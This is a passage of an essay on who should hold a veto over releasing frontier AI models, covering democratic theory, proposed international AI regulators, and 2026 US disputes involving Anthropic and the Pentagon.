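In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin showed that the principle becomes circular if it gives a vote only to the people whom a decision will actually affect. Suppose a new model may affect someone in Nairobi, but only if voters approve it. We can't tell whether she should vote until the vote is over, and the result may depend on whether she voted. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, and accepted that this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

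Many theorists prefer the narrower all-subjected principle, under which only the people a rule binds should have a say in making it. In a country sealed off from the world, the two principles would give the same people a say, but they give different people a say over a frontier model. Suppose a US regulator must decide whether a Californian company may release a model that it plans to sell in the United States and Germany but not in Kenya.

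| Person | Could the decision affect them? | Does it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager at the developer | Yes | Yes, because the company must obey |
| An American who never uses AI | Yes, if someone misuses the model | Only in that she lives under the statute behind it |
| A doctor in Munich who wants the model | Yes, if the regulator blocks it | No |
| A shopkeeper in Nairobi who never sees it | Yes, if someone misuses the model | No |

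Under the all-affected principle, all four should have a say. Under the all-subjected principle, the doctor and the shopkeeper have no claim, even though the shopkeeper could lose her life while the manager could lose only a bonus. This is awkward for anyone who thinks democracy should protect people from other people's decisions.

The narrower principle may also turn out to be broad. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin points out that states already write laws for foreigners abroad. They claim the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency or plans terrorism against them, wherever it happens. If Congress made it a crime for anyone anywhere to use a frontier model in a cyberattack on the United States, the doctor and the shopkeeper would both be subject to it. Similarly, the EU's AI Act binds American developers that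 sell in Europe, whose managers mostly can't vote there.

Goodin proposes a higher tier of government that would handle only cross-border issues, with one vote for each person. He doesn't want Kenyans to vote for the US Congress. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) had already argued that ideally there need be no limit on who may vote, but there must be limits on what they may vote about.

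Goodin's defence of equal votes may not apply to an agency that only approves AI models. People have unequal stakes in any one decision, and he thinks equal votes are fair when a government handles so many issues that the stakes roughly balance out. He doubts that this works for a special-purpose body such as a water board, and the AI agency would also be one. It might have to give more weight to people with more to lose, but Goodin warns that people asked how much they have to lose would have every reason to exaggerate.

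Another chapter in the collection that Fung and Gray edited suggests a more modest version, in which the strength of a person's claim would depend on how far a decision affects her basic chances to develop her abilities and govern her own life. Her say could be a right to bring a legal claim, or representation by an advocacy group, instead of a vote. The shopkeeper's interest in surviving would then count for far more than a tourist's interest in a better translation app. An American regulator could adopt some of this alone by hearing foreign hospitals and health ministries before it withdrew a model they relied on, though they would still have no power to remove the regulator if it ignored them.

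### What the proposed bodies would do

Proposals for a world AI regulator are older than the current models. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recommended an organisation that would begin as a place for debate and could later gain binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. The idea reached a wider public in May 2023, when Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that the most capable systems would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

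About 180 states belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each has one vote in its General Conference, and a board of 35 states makes most of the important decisions between meetings. The agency's inspectors check that governments aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. If they find a violation, the board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) discusses an AI version, whose inspectors might look for large data centres and examine them. However, the IAEA leaves the licensing of power stations to national regulators, so an AI agency with the same powers might detect a secret training run but could not stop a company from launching a product.

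Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. It would check whether a country's laws met an agreed minimum standard and whether its regulator enforced them. The national regulator would still deal with the developers, which should ease the concerns of governments that don't want foreign inspectors in their best laboratories. The scheme would not cover military AI.

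The certificate would matter because members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Enforcing these bans could be a condition of certification. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate, and could safely do so only if many others did too. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major countries could start the regime and that the trade rules would draw in the rest.

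That would be effective, but countries that joined later would find the standards already written. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the proposal's models, has about 40 members and assesses anti-money-laundering rules in some 200 jurisdictions, most of which have no seat when it adopts the standards. Trager and colleagues want the AI organisation's board to include states with and without frontier developers, as well as technical experts and civil society groups. They don't say in their summary how many seats each group would get, though the split could decide whose idea of acceptable risk prevailed.

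*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes much further, proposing a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and would require cloud computing companies to refuse to run such training. The suggested limit was 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Members would also restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. In return, members would share the consortium's scientific discoveries and, eventually, its profits.

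The consortium would need no veto over other developers' models, because no other developer could lawfully build one. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify how its members would vote, and they set aside the question of whether governments would agree to it.

Recent proposals rely less on a single laboratory. In March 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would jointly oversee audits of any development above a computing threshold, and could pause the work if the risk was unacceptable. That November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that believes superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit the largest training runs and some kinds of research, and verify compliance by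 tracking AI chips. The institute admits that governments do not yet have the political will for it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a petition that campaigners launched at the UN in September 2025, was less specific, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow.

| Design | Who would vote | Who would inspect | Who would enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
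| Inspection agency | Member states, mostly through a board | International inspectors | The Security Council, or states acting together |
| Certification of countries | A board of states, experts and civil society | The organisation checks regulators, who check companies | Member states, by restricting trade |
| Single developer | Not specified | Member states check one another's bans | Member states, through cloud companies and chip exports |
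| Treaty with a power to pause | The states that join | A network of national institutes | The institutes, by pausing development |
| US–Chinese coalition | Coalition members, under two leading states | Coalition members, by tracking chips | Coalition members |

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Robert Keohane's earlier work with Ruth Grant compared delegation and participation. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and Keohane ask when a global institution has the right to make rules. They begin by rejecting some familiar answers.

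Many lawyers hold that an institution is legitimate if states consented to it. Buchanan and Keohane reply that a dictatorship has no right to speak for its people, so its consent can't make an institution legitimate for them. Consent by democracies is worth more, but a small democracy has little real choice about joining the World Trade Organization, and even a willing government can't supervise everything that distant officials later do in its name. Democracies also tend to neglect foreigners. Giving every person in the world an equal say would solve that problem in theory, but there are no global parties, media or shared public debate through which people could use it.

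Their own standard has several tests. Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should continue to consent to the institution, and without that consent we should presume it illegitimate. The institution must not persistently violate basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative could provide much better, and it must act roughly in line with its own rules and goals. Outsiders must also be able to get the information they need to judge whether it meets these tests and to challenge its aims, including its choice of whom to answer to.

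The information test addresses a practical problem: insiders know far more than anyone else. Buchanan and Keohane compare the public to someone buying a used car. A buyer who can't inspect the engine may still notice that the seller won't let a mechanic near it. Similarly, if an institution keeps withholding what outsiders need to assess it, they have reason to presume it is illegitimate.

The single-developer consortium does badly on several of these tests. The United States and China might found it, and China is not a democracy. Smaller democracies that refused to join would lose access to advanced chips, so they would consent even less freely than they would to the trade body. The consortium probably wouldn't violate basic rights, although it would monitor its scientists' private lives and could have them jailed for leaking secrets.

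The consortium's benefits are harder to judge. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that putting safety research in one place could slow it down, since many groups with different approaches might learn faster. Certifying countries is a plausible alternative that would leave national regulators in charge. The consortium would be clearly better only if even well-regulated private developers were likely to cause a catastrophe.

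Secrecy is the consortium's worst problem. The consortium would divide its scientists into separate groups and make them sign strict non-disclosure agreements. It would vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. Buchanan and Keohane rely on independent experts to interpret an institution's conduct for everyone else, but under the consortium these experts could not lawfully train a comparable model, and former employees could not work on similar projects. After a few years, hardly anyone outside would know enough to tell whether the consortium was being careful.

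*Taking control* (2023), a later paper, also supports the consortium and claims that it would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. Under the paper's proposal, work would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe. Many world leaders have never won a fair election, and voters don't choose the experts. Without some further control, this arrangement would be guardianship on a global scale.

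Some of the secrecy is avoidable. A consortium has good reason to hide its model weights and any instructions for making weapons, but not its budget, its members' votes or its reasons for starting a new training run. Member parliaments could appoint inspectors with security clearance. Supporters might also appeal to Buchanan and Keohane's exception, under which an institution that fails a test may still be legitimate if the alternative is bad enough, nothing better is available and it is able and willing to improve. Whether people accept that argument will depend mainly on how large they think the danger is. Someone who expects uncontrolled development to kill everyone will think the exception applies, while someone who doubts that will see a monopoly that nobody can inspect.

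### Erman and Furendal's stricter demand

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists in Stockholm, are less willing to look for substitutes for democracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), they object that people often judge AI governance only by whether it prevents bad outcomes. They assume that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI falls short of it. In a companion article, they point out that transnational groups with no democratic authority have written many of the non-binding ethical guidelines on AI.

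Broadly, their approach entitles people to control a body's aims together, as equals, but it doesn't require an election for every job. Specialists may carry out those aims if a democratic process has given them the authority. Under the certification scheme, for instance, inspectors could decide whether Brazil's regulator was doing its work. But the minimum standard would determine how much danger the whole world had to accept, so adopting it would require democratic control. A few seats for civil society groups wouldn't provide that, since nobody elects the groups.

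Buchanan and Keohane would answer that the conditions for such control don't exist across borders and won't for a long time, and that insisting on it may deprive us of institutions that could save lives. Erman and Furendal, like other critics of output legitimacy, can reply that usefulness alone doesn't entitle an institution to obedience.

Neither side's argument does much to support national regulators. If a global body lacks authority over a shopkeeper in Nairobi because she had no equal part in setting its aims, then an American agency that exposes her to the same risk lacks authority over her too. The stricter standard therefore counts against national regulation at least as much as against the international bodies that would replace it.

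### The case for leaving decisions to states

Defenders of national jurisdiction point out that the elections, legislatures and courts that hold regulators to account are nearly all national. There is no world electorate, and most international organisations are immune from suit in national courts. The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1999 that international organisations can't be democratic. He thought that citizens, who have trouble controlling even their own country's foreign policy, would have far less control over bargains among many governments. He concluded only that nobody should call such organisations democratic, not that countries should abandon them.

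Giving each state one vote gives people in small states more voting power than people in large ones. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India, with over 1.4 billion. The least populous 97 of the 193 members form a majority, though well under a tenth of the world's people live in them. Weighting votes by population would favour India and China, while weighting them by wealth would favour the countries that already have the AI developers.

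Powerful states can also ignore a ruling. When the International Court of Justice found in 1986 that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, the US government rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. China rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Nearly all frontier developers are based in these two countries, so an AI body that could not bind them would control very little.

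Some states can influence an international body instead of defying it. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund applied its lending conditions inconsistently in the 1990s and was more lenient toward countries with rich and powerful patrons. A body that certified countries would face the same temptation to be lenient when a large economy failed to meet its standards. A ban on AI from the United States would hurt many members far more than a trade ban against a small country, which does them little harm.

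Another worry is that a world body's mistakes would reach further than a national regulator's. If a national regulator wrongly blocks a model, people elsewhere may still be able to use it, and their experience may show that the regulator was wrong. A wrongful block by a world body would apply everywhere, and neither the developer nor the users could turn to a different regulator. Officials also have less reason to admit a mistake when no rival is doing better.

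Internationalists have a good answer to this for only some dangers. If one lenient country allows the release of a model that helps people make a pandemic virus, every stricter country suffers too. Variety among regulators does not protect against that, and for such risks a common minimum standard is worth some loss of choice. The argument is much weaker for harms that stay in one country, such as bad legal advice, because each country can set its own rules and learn from the others. Goodin also favours handling matters locally when local governments can do so effectively. Of the designs above, certification of countries comes closest to this division, since it would set a common minimum and leave decisions beyond it to national regulators, with their courts and legislatures.

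### The Atomic Energy Agency's record

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, then dismantled them. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and opened its facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the former programme in March 1993. Inspectors compared the enrichment plant's operating records with the remaining stock of highly enriched uranium, visited the sites and found no sign that the government was hiding anything. Their findings meant that other countries could believe South Africa without relying on its word.

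North Korea had also joined the treaty, and in 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors analysed samples and found evidence that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the agency's board reported the violation to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. An agreement with the United States froze the main plutonium programme for some years. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006.

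The inspectors did their job well in both countries, but South Africa's government wanted the world to believe that it had disarmed, while North Korea's wanted the bomb. The agency could detect North Korea's violation but had no power to stop it, and the states with some power disagreed about using it. An AI inspectorate would probably work well for governments that wanted to prove they were keeping an agreement, but would have much less effect on one that had decided to break it.

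The nuclear system is also openly unequal. The treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and obliges only the others to accept full inspections. Those five are the permanent members of the Security Council. Many governments have resented this arrangement for decades. The United States and China might well demand a similar privilege in AI, which would leave an international AI body with the least authority over the countries most likely to produce a dangerous model.

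Inspecting AI could be harder still. Chesterman observes that nuclear energy depends on well-defined techniques and particular materials, while AI is a loose term for methods with a huge range of uses. Atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and he expects weaponised AI to be neither. Large data centres are also hard to hide, which is why so many proposals concentrate on chips. But a trained model is a file that someone can copy onto ordinary storage and carry across a border.

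### What exists in late 2026

No international body is known to have the power to block or withdraw a frontier model. The UN General Assembly created two new institutions in August 2025, but neither has anything close to that power. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It produces an annual report on the evidence, and the report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others exchange views. The Assembly scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

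Even the scientific panel met resistance. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American official had told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. Chesterman finds no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the Atomic Energy Agency. He notes that the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact doesn't mention such an agency, although the secretary-general had been enthusiastic about one.

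In July 2025 China proposed a different forum, a World AI Cooperation Organization, to coordinate development and rules, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is the first binding international treaty on the subject. It obliges governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they and others use AI, but it creates no body that could order a company to withdraw a model.

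National institutes do most of the technical work. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes, with Kenya as the only African founder and China not among them. The network has run joint testing exercises and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose turning it into a body that could pause AI development. It has no such authority, and each institute has only the powers its own government gives it. The network's members could agree on how to measure a danger long before they agree on who may act on the result.

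The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Neither government is known to have offered the other any say over a release. If they agreed on limits, they could restrain most of the world's frontier developers without waiting for a treaty organisation. The other 191 members of the United Nations would then have to live with limits they had no part in setting.

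## The case against giving outsiders a veto

Many people object to developers' power because a few unelected executives decide what risks everyone else must run. Critics of an outside veto argue that the same objection applies to Anthropic's trustees, the verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would license and the inspectors of a world AI agency, who would also be few and unelected.

Supporters of outside bodies argue that the public shouldn't have to depend on an executive's character, even if he is wise and public-spirited. Critics ask why the public should depend on a trustee's character instead. They can raise this objection without claiming that outsiders would be foolish or corrupt.

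A second decision-maker can also make it harder to tell who is responsible. If an outside body approves a model and people die after its release, the company's managers can point to the approval, and the body can blame the managers for what they failed to tell it.

### Dahl's argument against guardianship

Before Robert Dahl expressed doubt that international organisations could be democratic, he made the best-known modern case against rule by experts. He chose nuclear weapons as his test because he thought hardly any subject gave experts a stronger claim to decide. The questions are highly technical, and no other government decision could kill so many people.

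In *Democracy and its critics*, Dahl (1989) set out to answer a serious defence of guardianship, which he gave to an imaginary advocate called Aristos. Aristos points out that democrats already think governing requires competence, since they don't let children vote, and asks why they shouldn't then look for the most competent people available. A defender can also dismiss the failures of real officials, because those officials were never guardians in Plato's sense. On this view, true guardians would combine technical knowledge with moral understanding and the virtue to act on both, and a society that wanted such people could select and train them.

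In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) began his answer with moral understanding. Years of studying missiles don help anyone decide whether a country may threaten a massacre to prevent one, whether it should fire back once its own cities are gone, or when surrender would be better than fighting on. Dahl suspected that such work might even dull a person's moral sense, because people who plan for nuclear war have good reason not to think about it too closely.

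Dahl accepted that policy needs technical knowledge that most people lack, but he doubted that this knowledge qualifies anyone to rule. Specialists know one subject well, while a policy usually involves several. To test anyone who claimed broader wisdom, he suggested asking for their policies in a dozen fields and having specialists in each field grade the answers. Experts also rely on assumptions about the world that no science has established. For example, American planners put several warheads on each missile although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did.

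Expertise helps even less when a decision involves risk. Dahl cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a flu epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. Both would save 200 people on average, and most people chose the certain one. But when the researchers described the same programmes by how many people would die, most chose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. A panel of security experts might likewise feel differently about the same safeguards depending on whether they are described as stopping 98% of attacks or letting 2% through.

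Dahl imagined two strategies for preventing nuclear war. The first had a substantial chance of preventing it indefinitely, but if it failed, nearly every American would die. The second was much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. He thought no expert could say which strategy was correct, and in real policy nobody knows the odds either.

Finally, guardians who knew what was best might not do it. Dahl cited Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt, and John Stuart Mill's view that people are safe from others only to the extent that they can protect themselves. Twentieth-century authoritarian governments also claimed to be guardians of the common good. Subordinates gave their leaders distorted information, and none of these governments found a satisfactory way to identify and train good rulers or remove bad ones.

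Dahl objected to guardianship, in which the people could remove their ruler only by revolution. He contrasted this with delegated authority, which the people can take back, and concluded that technical experts should work under political control. The EU's scientific panel does, since it can only alert the Commission. A regulator that a legislature can abolish also differs from guardianship. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust resembles it more, because the trustees choose their successors and voters cannot recall them, though Congress could still pass a law that took the decision away from both the company and the trust.

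His argument has weak points when applied to AI. He valued democracy partly because people learn from their mistakes, but that helps little if a single mistake could kill millions. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, a later article on nuclear weapons and democracy, gives the extreme case of nuclear war. Such wars move so fast, and so few people start them, that nobody can reverse a decision to launch. A developer that has let people download a dangerous model can't reverse that decision either.

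One of Dahl's own examples also counts against elected control. The "Football" is the briefcase that holds the coded messages a US president would use to order a nuclear strike. The official responsible for it from Lyndon Johnson's presidency to Jimmy Carter's wrote that no new president got more than one memo about its contents, and that nobody told them when the contents changed. Voters had given these presidents authority over the weapons, but the presidents hardly knew how they would use that authority.

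### Critics with little else in common

Other objections to an outside veto don't draw on Dahl, and they conflict with one another. R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, distrusts the officials who would hold the power. After the order against Fable 5, it argued that the government had in effect imposed compulsory approval, although the president's own executive order had ruled that out. It warned that once one administration has used such a power, any later one can use it against an inconvenient company without having to show that anyone was harmed. It also expects companies to game rules that look arbitrary, and foreign governments to build their own AI instead of relying on American models.

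Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 post by Dean Ball, argues that officials without a safety standard can't tell a developer what would satisfy them, so they will refuse every request for a public release. Ball also worries that if only the government and a few approved companies can use the most capable AI in the meantime, people who already have a great deal of power will gain more, and the public won't see what they do with it. He shares the government's fear of catastrophic risk but objects to its method.

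R Street asks for rules that are "durable and predictable" but does not specify which ones. Opponents of licensing often favour disclosure and liability. Disclosure laws like California's let customers, journalists and legislators react to what a company reports. Under liability law, a court decides after an injury whether the company took reasonable care. The judge has to apply the same law whether or not the president likes the company, and nobody needs to predict the harm. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit adds the least deterrence against the worst harms.

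Other critics think it is a mistake to demand democratic control of private technology. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Two of his five objections are that wider participation would duplicate what existing institutions do, and that it would use resources in ways that create injustices of their own. He would rather make existing government institutions more democratic. His argument therefore counts against a citizens' assembly with a veto over each release, but hardly at all against a regulator that a legislature sets up and supervises.

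In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries that some people use "democracy" to mean finding out what the good majority believes and organising all of society around it, including the people who disagree. An outside body that took this view could block a model because most people disliked its answers, even if the model endangered nobody. Someone who shares this worry would want legislatures to pass general laws against harmful acts and leave adults to choose their own software.

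In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible at first but mistaken. The disagreement is partly about what "democratising" means. Someone who thinks a vote on every new model would be absurd can still want elected legislators to decide how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

Critics of corporate power also object, but from the opposite side to R Street. They think private boards make companies look restrained while leaving them in control. When Facebook announced the first members of its Oversight Board in 2020, the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan complained that it had no influence over anything that really mattered, such as how the company's software selected content to promote. Companies can use a panel this way even when a government sets it up. The German philosopher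 Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, said in 2019 that the group had given in to industry pressure and dropped the "red lines" he was drafting. He called the result "ethics washing".

New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* makes a similar criticism of how companies talk about democratising AI. They mean that more people can use it or benefit from it, which doesn't give those people an equal say in decisions about it. These critics would mostly replace private boards with ordinary legislation that sets duties a company can't amend and lets a public agency enforce them. R Street's fear of discretion would apply to that agency too.

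### The developer already decides

A few executives now decide whether to release each frontier model, though critics of an outside veto often write as if nobody would hold that power without one. Dahl's objections apply to these executives too, and they earn money from a release, which members of a well-designed outside body would not. If it is wrong for unelected people to decide for everyone, the present arrangement is also wrong, so critics have to show that outsiders would be worse.

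A defender of the developers could answer that selling a product isn't ruling, and that a baker doesn't need a mandate from the town to choose what to bake. But a baker's mistakes rarely hurt anyone who didn't buy his bread, so the analogy works better for a model that gives bad recipes than for one that could help make a virus.

This reply shows that the developer shouldn't decide alone, but not that any particular outsider should have a veto. Giving that power to an outsider without checking that it is fit to hold it might leave the public no better off, or worse off.

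### When moving power reduces domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit says that one person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning at will and without having to take the other's interests into account. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. Even if the master never gives a cruel order, the slave is unfree, because the slave's good treatment depends on the master's mood.

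Interference without domination is also possible. A court interferes with someone when it fines her, but it doesn't dominate her if she can challenge the law and help to change it. Pettit warned that a state strong enough to protect people from private masters could become a master itself. He proposed making its power contestable through elections, published laws, appeals and the division of authority among several institutions.

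He had employers, husbands and governments in mind, so applying the idea to the release of a model stretches it a little. The developer doesn't set out to interfere with anyone in particular. Still, if it knowingly exposes strangers to a danger and doesn't have to consider them, they depend on its goodwill much as the slave depends on his master's.

An outside veto can spread power over a model's release without giving any to the people who live with the results. Suppose the developer sets up a trust whose members can block any release without giving reasons and choose their own successors. The shopkeeper in Nairobi, who could die if someone misuses the model, is somewhat safer because two groups now have to agree before anyone can expose her to that risk. The doctor in Munich, who wants the model, is more dependent than before because either group can now deny it to her as it pleases. Neither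 woman can make the trustees explain their decisions.

Suppose a statute lets a minister approve or block any model for any reason. The developer can no longer dominate the shopkeeper through a reckless release, but the minister can dominate the developer, and both women depend on him as well. R Street fears this arrangement. The minister's voters could remove him, which helps them if they notice what he is doing, but the doctor and the shopkeeper are not among those voters.

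An agency with the same veto would reduce domination if it could use the power only for stated dangers, had to give reasons and could lose in court. The official's opinion of the developer would then matter much less. The veto would also have to constrain the developer in practice, because nothing would change for the shopkeeper if the developer could ignore the agency or move the release abroad. Existing proposals give most of these protections to the developer. People who bear the risk can seldom challenge an approval, so even a good agency might leave them dependent on its goodwill.

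### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government accused Anthropic, an AI developer, of claiming the kind of unelected veto that critics fear. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using its Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would direct killing without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two.

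According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that his department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it, and gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law on such supplies, to make the company provide it without its limits.

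Anthropic still refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the armed forces' destiny, "not unelected tech executives". He also banned military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to their military work.

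Amodei had said the day before that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic made the narrower claim that it knew what its models could not yet do reliably, and it would not supply them for two uses that it considered unsafe or a threat to democracy. Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic had once suggested that officials call the company in real time when they wanted an exception. That would have been much closer to a veto than a fixed contract term, because a military operation might have had to wait for an executive to respond. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

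Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more moderate version of the government's case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier on which the military depends creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This argument is weaker if the military can buy another model, and Hegseth himself said that he had other suppliers. But if every frontier developer imposed the same two limits, private companies would in effect be making military policy, and Hegseth's complaint would be much stronger.

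Neither side's claim protects the Americans whom the military might watch. Their privacy depends on Anthropic's executives continuing to refuse if only the company's contract prevents the surveillance, and on existing law if the contract goes. Anthropic says nobody wrote that law with AI surveillance in mind. Congress could settle the question with an ordinary statute that bound the Pentagon whichever model it used.

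Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Winner | Anthropic, on almost all its claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism and gave it no chance to respond first | The Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable |
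| Result | The designation under the first law was unlawful | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but it could not damage Anthropic's other business because of the company's views. The evidence also undercut the fear of sabotage, since Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. In Pettit's terms, the contractor ban was the clearest case of domination in the dispute, because an official could threaten a company's livelihood out of resentment at what it had said.

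The appeals court in Washington considered a different danger, that Anthropic might build restrictions into the models it supplied. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions, because the law before it did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

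The power that the majority upheld is narrower than Hegseth's original ban and looks more like a customer's refusal to buy. But it is still broad if an openly stated restriction is enough to trigger it, because the government could then give any contractor that insists on limits the same label as a saboteur. Some supporters of outside oversight saw this danger, including Dean Ball and Fathom, the group that campaigns for licensed verifiers. Both joined a brief on Anthropic's side, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

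On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Each side had now accused the other of holding power that nobody could control. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

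## Whether election is enough: the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce who forced Claude Fable 5 offline, could claim to speak for American voters, and nobody at Anthropic could. He serves an elected president who can dismiss him, the Senate confirmed him, and his order of 12 June 2026 cited a statute that Congress had passed.

Some people think election is enough. By the reasoning of *Trump v. Slaughter*, an official who answers to the president is accountable to the people through him. Others think an elected government must also follow rules that people can know beforehand, explain its decisions and let someone independent review them. Schmidt's idea of throughput legitimacy and Pettit's idea of contestable power both support this view. Anthropic took the second position within hours of the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive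 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to need special attention. Developers could then volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. They could also choose those partners together with the government.

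The order added that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a compulsory licensing or preclearance requirement. R Street and other critics later cited that sentence against the administration. Read strictly, the sentence limited only the new framework, and another clause preserved departments' existing legal powers. The export controls that followed violated the order's spirit more clearly than its wording.

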